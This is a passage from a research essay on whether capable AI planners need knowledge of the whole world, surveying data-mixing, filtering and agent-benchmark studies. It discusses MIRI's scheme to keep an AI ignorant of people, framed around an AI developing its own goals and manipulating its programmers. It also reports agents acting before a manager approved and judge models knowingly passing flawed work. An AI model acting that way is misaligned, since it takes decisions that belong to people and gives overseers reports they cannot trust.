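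As models and training grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and only the mixture matters. If C is 10 for law and 5 for general text, and both exponents γ are 0.5, the best mixture is 80% law. If C is instead 1 for general text, the best mixture is 99% law.

On the partial-model view, general text should help with the basics, or when legal text runs out. Given enough fresh legal text, the best share of legal text in the training data should therefore approach 100% as scale grows. On the whole-world view, a large model should already have learned the obvious legal patterns, so its remaining errors should depend increasingly on the world the cases come from. General text should then keep a substantial share even when legal text is unlimited. This second prediction is less strict, because a model might infer the wider world from legal text alone, as MIRI's argument about shadows suggests.

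Shukor and colleagues take it that when domains don't overlap, the best mixture in the limit is almost all data from the target domain. Their main experiment with language models could not test this. It used seven domains, and if each had to make up at least 10% of the data, as in their standard design, none could exceed 40%. The formula is also biased toward mixing, because when the exponents are below 1, its best mixture always includes every domain that has any value.

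*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why the mixture of training data affects performance as it does. The theory assumes that domains share common skills, such as grammar and arithmetic, but differ in their rarer ones, which compete for space in the model. Suppose a model has room for 1,000 skills, and law shares 100 basic ones with general text. After training only on law, the model has 1,000 skills that help with law. After training on equal amounts of both, it has the 100 basic skills and 450 rarer ones from each, so only 550 help with law. In a simple version of the theory, error is inversely proportional to the number of useful skills, so the mixed model's error on law is 82% higher. A model ten times as large would make far fewer errors either way, but training on law alone would still be better.

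Dai and Zheng's theory assumes that domains don't share rare skills. The whole-world claim amounts to denying this. An unusual contract dispute, for example, might depend on a fact about shipping that also matters to insurers and engineers. The theory fits real losses better than earlier formulas and needs fewer adjustable constants, but this is weak evidence for the assumption, because the theory's predictions stayed accurate in a test on artificial data even when domains shared up to 40% of their rare skills.

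### What a gain would mean

Training on general text might improve a model's legal predictions by supplying facts about the world. A model could better predict the judgment in a lawsuit over a late delivery if its training text also explained how freight companies work. The consequence version of the whole-world argument relies on this kind of knowledge from outside the domain.

General text might also improve skills such as following a long chain of reasoning, which would fit Yudkowsky's argument about shared machinery. Or it might help only by adding more training text. A model trained repeatedly on the same few legal documents starts to memorise them, and adding text on any subject can prevent this. A gain from extra volume supports neither version of the argument, and only a gain from facts clearly supports the consequence version.

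### When domain data run out

The largest of these experiments suggests that the amount of data matters a great deal. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main example, the researchers trained models to predict German web pages by mixing a limited amount of German text with plentiful English.

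When only 50 million tokens of German were available, the best training mixture for a 539-million-parameter model was 1.9% German. The model trained on about 54 billion tokens, so it went through the German data about 20 times. Earlier work had found that returns diminish quickly after about four repetitions when a model trains only on the repeated data, but adding fresh English made many more repetitions useful.

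The researchers then trained the models on about 60 billion tokens of German, enough that no text had to be repeated. A higher share of German now always gave a lower loss, so adding English no longer helped. English had apparently helped before because there was too little German, not because it contained something that German lacked.

Their formula treats the problem largely as one of quantity. Reading a collection r times is worth as much as

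1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

fresh collections of the same size, where r₁ measures how slowly repetition loses its value. If r₁ is 10, eleven readings are worth about 7.3 fresh collections, and no number of readings is worth more than 11. General text never wears out in this way because the model always sees new pages.

German is a language rather than a domain, however. German web pages discuss law, football and house prices as English ones do, so training only on German still exposes a model to text about the whole world. The researchers found the same benefits from mixing with mathematical web pages, which are a better example of a domain, but they used at most a billion tokens of them, so their result for abundant data may not carry over to a narrow subject.

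They also separated the effects of quantity and quality. When they had only 26 million tokens of the best web text, it gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens of training, while a much larger collection of slightly worse text gave a lower loss of 2.33. When they cut all the collections to about the same size, the best text gave the lowest loss.

The timing of scarce data in training also matters. Developers usually pretrain a model on general text and then finetune it, or train it further, on the domain. Researchers have compared this with mixing the domain data into pretraining from the start, before finetuning. They trained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with about 300 million tokens of specialist data. Mixing in a few percent of specialist data lowered the final loss by 2.0% for written music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. For proofs,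 the model even outperformed one three times its size that was trained on the specialist data only in finetuning. Because general text made up at least 95% of the pretraining data for all these models, the comparison shows the value of introducing domain data early but not what the general text contributed.

### How long specialists should train together

Researchers can also vary the amount of general training directly. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted web pages into 16 groups by meaning. They trained one model on all the pages for a while, made 16 copies, and trained each copy on a single group.

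In this design, if the groups are equal in size, a specialist is trained on the same amount of text from its own subject no matter when the split happens, and only the amount of other text changes. The table shows this for models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total budget of 360 billion tokens.

| When the model splits | Own subject (billion tokens) | Other subjects (billion tokens) | Result |
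|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 22.5 | 0 | Much worse than never splitting |
| After 40 billion tokens | 22.5 | 37.5 | About the same as never splitting |
| Never | 22.5 | 337.5 | Baseline |

The best results came from splitting the model into specialists after 40 billion tokens but before the end of training. Training on other subjects therefore helped even with the amount of domain data held constant, but most of the benefit came early, and too much of it made the specialists worse. The order of training may explain part of this, because only a model that splits finishes its training on a single subject.

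For a budget of 720 billion tokens, the researchers calculated that it was best to split the model into specialists after 340 billion. On five specialist collections, including court opinions and medical papers, the split models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged 9.33% lower than that of a single model trained on everything. But more than 90% of each specialist's training data came from the shared stage.

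As the total budget grows, the best amount of shared training rises, as the whole-world claim would suggest, but the best fraction of the budget to spend on specialist training also rises.

Much smaller models, with 125 million parameters, did better without the shared stage. Seto and colleagues' explanation is that these models got plenty of training for their size even without it. A large model that starts on one subject may have too little training data. If so, part of the benefit of other subjects in the table again comes from the amount of data.

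Another of their experiments shows that shared training can help even when it supplies no relevant facts. They generated two phone books of 80,000 random names and numbers, trained a tiny model to memorise both, then split it into two copies and trained each on one book. When the books had no entries in common and training time was short, average accuracy was highest if the model spent 20% to 40% of the total time on both books before splitting. Presumably it was learning how to memorise an entry, which the two copies would otherwise have had to learn separately. With twice as much training, splitting at the start also gave perfect recall.

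### Models for medicine, finance and law

Developers of earlier specialist models disagreed about how much general text to include. In 2020, Microsoft researchers trained PubMedBERT from scratch on biomedical abstracts. It beat models that had started from general text on a collection of biomedical language tasks, which suggested that a specialist model with enough data from its own field didn't need general text. In 2023, Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter BloombergGPT on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text.

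Within months, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on several standard tests of financial language. It also did far better on medical exam questions than language models trained only on biomedical papers. But GPT-4 used much more computing power, and its training data probably included a good deal of finance and medicine. The results showed that a large general model could outperform a smaller specialist, but they did not show that training on other subjects would have improved a specialist of the same size and cost.

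Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the value of general text more directly in *LEGALMIDM*, adapting a Korean model with 11.5 billion parameters to legal tasks such as summarising cases and drafting complaints. They trained some versions only on legal data and others on both legal and general data. Adding general data improved performance on most legal tasks, both during continued training on ordinary text and during later training to follow instructions. For the instruction stage, they used seven parts general data to three parts legal.

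The general examples may have helped by teaching the model more about the world, which would support the whole-world claim because legal disputes can be about anything. Or they may have only preserved its writing and its ability to follow instructions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but the researchers' main worry was that a model trained only on law would forget what it already knew, including how to adapt to new requests.

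After specialist training, the finished model answered 65% of 100 legal multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45% for Llama 3.3, a general model about six times its size. Llama scored higher on a broad Korean knowledge test, 55% to 45%, but its greater general knowledge did not make it better than the specialist model at Korean law.

### Code, mathematics and reasoning

Programming is the most popular example of transfer between subjects. Several studies found that language models reason better when about a quarter of their training data is code, even on questions unrelated to programming. Code contains few facts about people or institutions, so the usual explanation is that models learn orderly reasoning from it.

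Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one subject improves performance in another in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, using a collection of 10 trillion tokens. They removed either standalone code or mathematics and added more of everything else to keep the total the same. Models trained with the code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, averaged across tests, than models trained without it. Their scores were 47% lower on olympiad problems and almost the same on simple word problems.

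The code itself may not have done any harm. If code made up 20% of the data, removing it and keeping the training the same length would leave room for 25% more of every other subject, including mathematics. The experiment shows that these models would have learned more mathematics from the other data than from the code, but not that they would have learned more if the code had been deleted and the training shortened.

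Training on mathematics raised programming scores by 37.11% on CodeForces, a set of competition problems, but lowered them by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does. Competition problems often depend on a mathematical idea, so the gain on CodeForces may come from mathematical knowledge that the problems require. But both subjects are formal, and that knowledge is not about the world outside them.

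Zhao and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier studies to different definitions of code. One earlier study included HTML pages and other formatted documents, which contain plenty of ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues kept documents that mix code with explanations in the training data for all their models and removed only standalone programs. They suspected that the explanations had produced the earlier gains. To test this, they replaced part of the mathematics data with passages that reason in explicit steps, without increasing the total amount of mathematics. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, although scores on simple word problems fell. The gain came from how the texts presented mathematics, or perhaps from their greater length and difficulty, rather than from covering more subjects.

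Other studies also find that a subject can help with one skill and hurt another. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models trained on more code were worse at everyday physical reasoning but somewhat better at questions about social situations, even though code is an unlikely source of facts about social life. The comparison covered only nine mixtures, with 25%, 35% or 45% code, and according to the study, results from small models may not hold for larger ones. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its formula because the effect of a mixture depends on the size of the model.

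The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training models on code made them worse at mathematics. Training them on "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth, made them better at mathematics and worse at code. The puzzles contain no useful facts about the world, so the improvement in mathematics is fairly clear evidence that the two share a skill. The decline in coding is harder to explain if a single core of intelligence improves performance in every subject.

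### Robots that learn from the web

Research on robots provides better evidence that facts from outside a domain can help. Pictures with descriptions are plentiful, but recordings of robots are scarce because someone usually has to operate the robot to make them. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) compared several kinds of extra data for training robots to handle objects. Diverse pictures and videos with text gave the largest improvements, particularly on tasks the robots had not practised and on following spoken or written instructions. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) also reports clear gains on object-handling tests when training includes pictures and text as well as robot actions.

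Suppose someone asks a robot to put the fruit in a bowl, and the table holds a lychee, a golf ball and a candle. If no recording of a robot includes a lychee, the robot has to learn what one looks like from other data. It then uses that fact about the world to choose an action.

Part of the benefit may still come from skills. In the first robot study, the extra data also preserved the system's ability to understand images and language, which training on robot actions alone can erode. Knowing what a lychee looks like is also much narrower than having a general model of people and institutions. The robots had short, clear tasks, and no regulator or competitor could affect their scores. The results support the weaker claim that some knowledge from outside the domain helps.

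### Telling facts from skills and volume

Researchers can test whether the volume of training data explains a gain by giving the model enough domain data that none is repeated. Sedova and colleagues did this for German, and the benefit of English disappeared. Seto and colleagues' design holds the amount of domain data constant, but the specialist models that split off at the start train on less text in total. A stricter version would give those models more new text on their own subject until the totals matched.

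Researchers can use synthetic text to test for skills, because they can generate exercises that contain almost no facts about the world. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, trained small programming models on such exercises. Ordinary Python code made up 70% of each model's training. Rubin varied how the other 30% was split between programming questions with answers and 12 families of generated exercises, which involved operations such as searching, planning and tracking changing values. All the models then had the same finetuning and made 20 attempts at each of 164 programming problems.

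With no exercises, the model solved 32 of the problems at least once, compared with 37 when exercises filled a quarter of the variable part. When exercises filled all of that part, the model solved only 26, one fewer than a model trained on Python code alone. A limited amount of abstract practice therefore seems to help, although the gain is only five problems.

Even here, the amount of training data could have affected the result. There were about 445,000 programming questions, and if each filled the model's 1,024-token window, 60,000 steps of training without exercises would have covered them all about ten times. Adding exercises reduced this repetition as well as providing practice.

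Rubin also tried an automatic method that gives more training time to whatever the model is learning fastest. Within the first 5,000 steps, it cut the programming questions to less than 5% of the variable part, and its models scored 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower than models trained on fixed mixtures. A model can quickly get better at an exercise without getting better at anything else, so improvement on a new subject does not by itself show transfer.

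Scrambling can separate the form of a text from its content. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers tried a version of this with code. They removed the spacing, shuffled the comments or rewrote programs as pseudocode and flowcharts to see which features of code affect reasoning. This tests the form of code but not the value of facts about the world. The random phone books come closer to testing that value, since they remove any connection between the facts in the two sets.

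A direct test of the consequence version would change facts about people and institutions in the training text but leave the language and reasoning intact. None of these experiments did so. Developers sometimes remove such facts so that a model won't learn them, but a test of transfer also has to preserve everything else a model could learn from the text. For example, researchers could train three models to predict how many volunteers will drop out of drug trials. They would train all three on the same trial records, adding ordinary text about jobs, transport and school holidays for the first model and more trial records for the second. For the third, they would add the same ordinary text with the facts changed, so that offices close on Tuesdays and schools have their long holiday in March.

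If the model trained on the true text predicted best, facts about the world would be the likely reason. If the models trained on true and altered text did equally well and both beat the third, which was trained on extra trial records, the gain would probably come from language or reasoning skills. The altered text could also make a model wrongly predict that volunteers are free on Tuesdays, which would exaggerate the value of the true facts. If the model trained on altered text did worse than the third, it might have learned something false.

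## Keeping a capable system ignorant of part of the world

Developers could in principle test the whole-world claim by hiding part of the world from a system. Suppose a system learned medicine without any information about how people think, work or organise themselves. If the claim is true, the system should eventually stop improving at medicine or work out much of what its developers had hidden. If the partial-model view is true, it could keep improving without working that out. Nobody has run this experiment with a strong system, but several writers have proposed similar experiments, and researchers have removed narrower subjects from the training of weaker models.

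### Proposals for ignorant systems

MIRI described one way to limit an AI's knowledge in its September 2025 note on medicine, where it also called medical facts shadows of a larger world. A weak AI would read medical papers and rewrite their ideas and facts in a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI only on the rewritten material. The second AI would learn about tumours and enzymes, but not about human psychology or how to reprogram itself.

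It isn't obvious what a bare medical fact would look like. Suppose a paper reports that a drug works less well at home than in hospital because patients forget some of their tablets. The weak AI could keep the results and drop the explanation, but the second AI might then have to infer that patients don't always take their tablets in order to predict results at home. The weak AI could remove that clue by also dropping the results at home, but doctors need those results.

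MIRI doesn't expect the ignorance to last. It thinks the second AI would need fairly general abilities to predict and steer events, and that a large enough one would probably develop goals of its own even if it learned only from the narrow data. MIRI hopes for a delay, perhaps long enough for the AI to produce major cures before it showed the kind of warning signs that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, already showed. It still calls the project "extremely dangerous", would trust only a handful of people to run it, and would prefer that nobody tried.

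This concedes a lot to the partial-model view. If a medicine-only AI could cure cancer before it understood people, the whole-world claim might hold only at levels of skill far beyond what most patients would ever need.

Yudkowsky had earlier considered restricting what an AI models rather than what it reads. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user and can't model minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. It would be less able to manipulate its programmers, and less likely to simulate people in enough detail that the simulations might be conscious. It could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, which Yudkowsky thought would be enough for some world-changing achievements. In 2021 he expected an AI that could design nanomachines to become superhuman at understanding people too. He expected this only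 by default, so the two views are compatible if designers could enforce the restriction.

Enforcing the restriction would be difficult. The AI would need to recognise reliably when it was modelling a person, and Arbital counts a model of anything that people partly affect. In a drug trial, that could cover missed appointments, hospital records and even the amount of the drug in a patient's blood. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but they couldn't keep up with an AI that proposed one every second. One reader doubted that anybody would give up so much ability for safety, and thought that an AI that became dangerous as soon as it thought about people must have something deeply wrong with it.

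Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers can limit an AI's task without limiting its knowledge. A translation system, for example, can benefit from knowing a great deal about the world, but its training data, objective and computing resources still keep it translating. Similarly, he expected systems that study cancer biology to perform experiments in particular laboratories, within limits on their resources and side effects. An earlier report of his, published by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, came closer to MIRI's approach. It proposed separating the capacity to learn from knowledge of a domain, then controlling which specialised knowledge each problem-solver received and kept.

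Drexler's later view is compatible with the whole-world claim, since a system could need wide knowledge and still do only its job. He disputes that wide knowledge must make the system dangerous. Translation is a favourable example, though, because a translation system has little to gain from affecting anything beyond the text. A drug planner scored on cured patients could raise its score a lot by influencing regulators, so the limits on its task would have to be much stronger.

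### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology related to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

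On questions about harmless but related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because a model can guess well without knowing the subject. For example, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original version of the test. The researchers found no overall loss on tests of 53 other academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning or reading comprehension.

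The filtered models lacked the facts but could still reason well with them when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. A system with access to a library might therefore soon fill the gaps in its knowledge.

Filtering differs from unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge after a model has acquired it. An unlearned model often still stores the knowledge, and a few hundred steps of further training can bring it back. With one unlearning method, even training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon restored the removed biology knowledge. The same training did not restore it in the filtered models, which suggests that they had not stored it.

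Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data while trying to keep biology. They filtered individual tokens, so they could remove a document's medical passages and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, and in one answer it described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its biology scores fell slightly, but its scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not.

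The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. If larger models were better at reconstructing medicine from the rest of human knowledge, the gap should have shrunk. However, these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a model that can reason at length might reconstruct much more.

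Protein models show a similar pattern. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Larger models were better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Models trained without viral proteins achieved 99% of this improvement on other proteins but only about 36% on viral ones (confidence interval 13% to 60%). Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses.

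Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing some viral families had little effect on predictions for the others. The models seem to have learned each family largely from its own examples rather than from general principles about viruses. Some skill did carry over from non-viral proteins to viral ones. Further training on measured mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap on viral proteins between the filtered model and an unfiltered model without that training. But the same training helped the unfiltered model more.

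All the protein models, filtered or not, learned only from sequences, with no text about people or institutions, yet their predictions kept improving up to the largest size. This supports the partial-model view for much the same reason AlphaFold does, but only for a prediction task that people hardly affect.

Undoing the ignorance can also take little computing or data. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost viral performance with less than $80 of computing. In *DETER* (2026), a language model of about a billion parameters, trained without most medical text, caught up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers after reading about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a book. Part of this improvement may have come from learning how doctors write rather than from learning medicine. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were tested on questions about specific facts, resisted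 up to 300 million tokens of retraining. Still, rapid relearning is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's shared-machinery argument.

### Clues in what remains

Removing a fact from the training data may leave clues to it. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in those documents.

*Connecting the Dots* tested whether a model could reconstruct a censored fact in this way. Besides identifying Paris from a list of distances, the models estimated a coin's bias after training on individual flips. They also learned functions from examples. After seeing pairs such as 19 and 6, a model could explain that the function divides by three and rounds down. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so stronger models may be better at this. But GPT-3.5 learned only some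 of the functions.

These experiments hid less than MIRI's proposal would. The model could recognise Paris because its earlier training had taught it where Paris is, what a city is and what people eat there. The researchers hid only the connection between Paris and an unfamiliar label. *Out-of-Context Abduction* has the same limitation, because GPT-4o first learned descriptions of the fictitious chatbots and then matched new text to them. A medicine-only AI would have no description of human society to match its clues to. It would have to invent the concept of a holiday, for example, before it could explain missed appointments in late December. The small model that Vafa and colleagues trained on planets' orbits faced a task more like this, and it showed no sign of having discovered gravity.

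The filtering experiments are also a closer comparison, because the models never learned most of the missing subject. They didn't reconstruct it, but their internal states roughly separated it from other subjects. When Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on those states, it distinguished medical from non-medical words almost as well as it did with an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. It was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A medicine-only AI might similarly represent that something outside its data affects patients, without being able to predict what that something will do.

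### Skills that depend on other skills

A system may need practice on other material before it can learn medicine, even if medicine itself requires no facts about people. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this kind of dependence with small neural networks and 16-digit strings of zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four digits contained an odd number of ones. In the difficult task, it had to do the same for all 16 digits together. A network that has learned the simple tasks can combine their answers to solve the difficult one. For example, if the four groups are odd, odd, even and odd, the total is odd.

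The researchers trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the difficult one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the difficult task did. Broad training made learning possible here, even though the finished skill used only information from the 16 digits.

The experiment by Michaud and colleagues is a weak analogy for medicine and psychology, because its simple tasks were parts of the difficult one. They call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text, although Waymo has since started using a general model for unusual scenes. MIRI's second AI might need practice with arithmetic or cause and effect before it could learn medicine, but the weak AI could supply practice material that doesn't mention people.

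Developers could also train a general model and then cut away everything the job doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues found this difficult because different skills can be spread across the same neurons. When they tried to remove one skill and keep another, the one they wanted to keep quickly got worse. Even after heavy cutting, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted skill. Training the network further with a reward for using fewer connections solved both problems in their small networks.

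They then cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, so knowledge of Python was apparently not concentrated in any one place. Cutting down and retraining the model still needed less data than training a small Python model from scratch, so the general training had been a useful start. The researchers did not test how much else the reduced models still knew.

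Developers can keep subjects more separate if they plan for it from the start. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a network with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module left a model much like one never trained on that module's data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a related method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology knowledge, this method damaged other knowledge less than filtering the training data did. The paper's stricter filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, presumably because they contain biology too.

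Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or whether its abilities come from a single unified algorithm, a question close to the one that divided Ngo and Yudkowsky. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want into a smaller system, but if there is a single algorithm, it may be hard to build a narrow system that is equally strong. Removable modules are some evidence that knowledge of different subjects can be kept separate, though all the modules depend on the rest of the network for reasoning and language.

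### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence. They propose aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do at all. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

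They expect the best system at any particular task to be a specialist, because computing power and model capacity are limited and training on one task can harm performance on another. They cite AlphaFold and doubt that an AI that also folds laundry would match a specialist at protein folding. They allow one exception, for a general system that develops specialised parts internally. This exception makes their prediction hard to test, because if a general model outperformed the specialists, they could describe it as a collection of specialists.

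Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern to learn. Medicine and psychology might have a great deal in common that a single system could exploit. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but we can't tell from the theorem which real tasks do.

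They also don't want specialists to be ignorant. They recommend that a system first learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data, then use a world model to plan and adapt quickly. A protein specialist built this way could know a lot about the rest of the world while devoting most of its capacity to proteins. Their argument therefore supports specialised training more than the partial-model view.

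### Removing a topic and removing people

The filtering experiments show that developers can remove one topic and leave nearly everything else intact, which is evidence against the idea that every subject depends on every other. But the experiments removed only a small subject, whereas MIRI's proposal would remove most of the world and keep one subject. If a model still does well at law after losing virology, that shows law doesn't depend on virology. To find out whether medicine depends on psychology, researchers would have to remove psychology and test the model on medicine.

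Information about people and institutions is also much harder to remove than dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues could find dangerous biology by its vocabulary, in less than a tenth of their documents. Almost every document reveals something about people, if only because a person wrote it for other people to read. A filter strict enough to remove all such information might leave little except formulas, measurements and molecular sequences. If a model trained on what remained did badly at medicine, it might have had too little to learn from.

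O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. For example, when other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. A rough understanding of what people want is probably more like a general tendency than a precise fact, so removing a few topics might hardly affect it.

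Replacing facts with false ones would avoid the shortage of text, but it is unreliable too. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained their filtered models on the results. The models often scored higher on real biology afterward. The researchers suspected even false biology had made the models better at guessing the answers. An experiment that altered facts about offices and school holidays could fail in the same way.

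Finally, all these models were predictors, and the researchers tested them on fixed questions or data. A planner running a drug trial would keep receiving evidence about people from its own results, for example when volunteers arrived late, dropped out or lied about taking their tablets. Developers could hide this evidence only by hiding some of the results the planner was supposed to improve.

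## Observations that would separate the two views

Most of the evidence so far comes from predictors, or from general models already trained on nearly every subject, and defenders of either view can explain it. Six measurements would be harder to explain away, and researchers have published rough versions of some of them.

### Removing knowledge at rising levels of skill

The most direct test is to remove off-domain knowledge from systems that differ only in skill and measure whether the loss in performance grows with skill. If excelling requires modeling the whole world, a weak planner should lose little, because most of its mistakes are still within the domain, while a strong planner should lose a lot. If a partial model is enough, the loss should stay small or shrink as better planners find plans that work whatever happens outside the domain.

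*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) reports the closest published test. Hsu and Lu gave four OpenAI models the same 18 customer-service tasks in different settings. In one, a single assistant held all the shop's information and could carry out every action. In another, Hsu and Lu divided the information and powers among six participants, who did not announce what they could do and never referred the model to one another. Dividing them lowered the success rate by 63 percentage points for the oldest model, 30 for the next, and 11 for each of the two newest.

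The loss shrank as the models improved, as the partial-model view predicts. But the experiment only moved the knowledge elsewhere, so the newer models may have needed just as many facts and been better at getting them. The newest model got the right participant to act in 75% of the cases where the task required it, compared with 27% for the oldest. The participants were also language models, and Hsu and Lu could not separate the effects of bad questions from those of bad answers.

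A shrinking performance loss would be ambiguous even if researchers had removed the knowledge. A strong planner might perform well without it, or might have inferred it from the domain's own data, as expected under the inference version of the whole-world argument. Researchers would have to check what the planner had inferred as well as how well it performed.

### Specialists and general models over several years

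Researchers could also compare the best specialist and the best general model on the same test every year. If the whole-world claim is right, general models should overtake specialists as performance approaches the best attainable, and stay ahead even of specialists with equal computing power and domain data. If the partial-model view is right, specialists with those resources should keep their lead.

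The gap between the specialist's and the general model's error rates can be misleading on its own, so researchers should also track the ratio. If the specialist's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the general model's falls from 30% to 3%, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, but the general model still makes three times as many errors.

Researchers comparing general and specialist models should also record what each system cost and which tools it used. Success by a general model that calls specialist programs, as GPT-6.2 did to design proteins, does not clearly support either view, and neither does success by a specialist that began as a general model. Even if a general model wins a fair comparison, the advantage might come from practice at reasoning rather than from facts about the world. The same ambiguity is the main difficulty in interpreting studies of data mixtures.

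### Sorting the failures of deployed planners

Researchers could also check what share of a planner's failures happened because it lacked a fact from outside the domain. If excelling requires modeling the whole world, that share should rise as the planner improves and stops making easier mistakes. If a partial model is enough, most failures should still have causes within the domain, or the missing outside facts should be the same few each time, such as one regulator's deadlines.

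Most tests of AI agents give them little chance to fail in this way. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is whatever remains hard once someone has the goal, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when the work depends on other people, who may hold the information or have to give permission. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 (23%) are presented as including any organisational feature.

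Even a detailed list of failures may not include the evidence needed to separate the two views. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long projects from many professions and sorted the failures of one that ran on Claude Opus 4.7. They attributed 47% to a wrong or abandoned approach, 31% to missing knowledge or invented information, and 22% to poor execution. Gaps in domain knowledge made up 25 of the 31 percentage points.

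A language model sorted the mistakes by whether an expert in the domain would have avoided them. But experts also know a lot about the world outside their domain. An experienced hospital scheduler knows that nurses with children want time off during the school holidays, so a planner that didn't account for this would seem to lack domain knowledge. To separate the two views, the model would have to sort mistakes by whether the missing fact is about the domain or about the world outside it.

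*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) came closer by giving agents a simulated workday among colleagues played by other language models. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to move a local show. The best agent rebuilt the schedule correctly, but in two of three attempts it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. Across all tasks, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. On tasks with both kinds of check, the strongest agents had passed every technical check in 79% of their failures.

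This is weaker evidence for the whole-world claim than it looks, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were technically easy and organisationally hard, so most failures were bound to be organisational. The agents could also have found the facts they needed. The advertiser's contract, for example, was in the agent's files. *CL-bench Life* (2026) reports a similar problem in everyday tasks, where models more often misuse the information in front of them than ignore it. More knowledge of the world might not prevent such failures.

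Asking a model to judge finished work can help distinguish a fact it lacks from one it fails to use. Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge completed workdays without showing them the checks. In 14% of the cases where a model approved a day that contained a mistake, it had noticed the mistake and let it go. In 47% it did not mention the mistake, and in 39% it described the act and called it right. In those last cases, the models apparently either did not understand who was entitled to decide or disagreed with the people who had set the standard.

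The same study provides some evidence on whether general ability brings an understanding of people. Across 15 models, a broad index of capability correlated at 0.87 with performance on most checks, but at only 0.30 with keeping confidences. This counts somewhat against the idea that greater capability automatically brings social competence. However, the result is based on 36 checks, and a model that leaks a secret may still understand secrecy well. One common mistake was refusing to reveal a secret in a way that hinted at what it was.

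An agent's mistakes can also come from missing a very narrow fact about people. *AutoBuddy* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated workplace opened 1,663 tasks they should have left alone, mostly requests that were old or meant for someone else. Knowing which requests belong to a colleague is useful, but it is much narrower than a general model of institutions.

### Looking inside the planner

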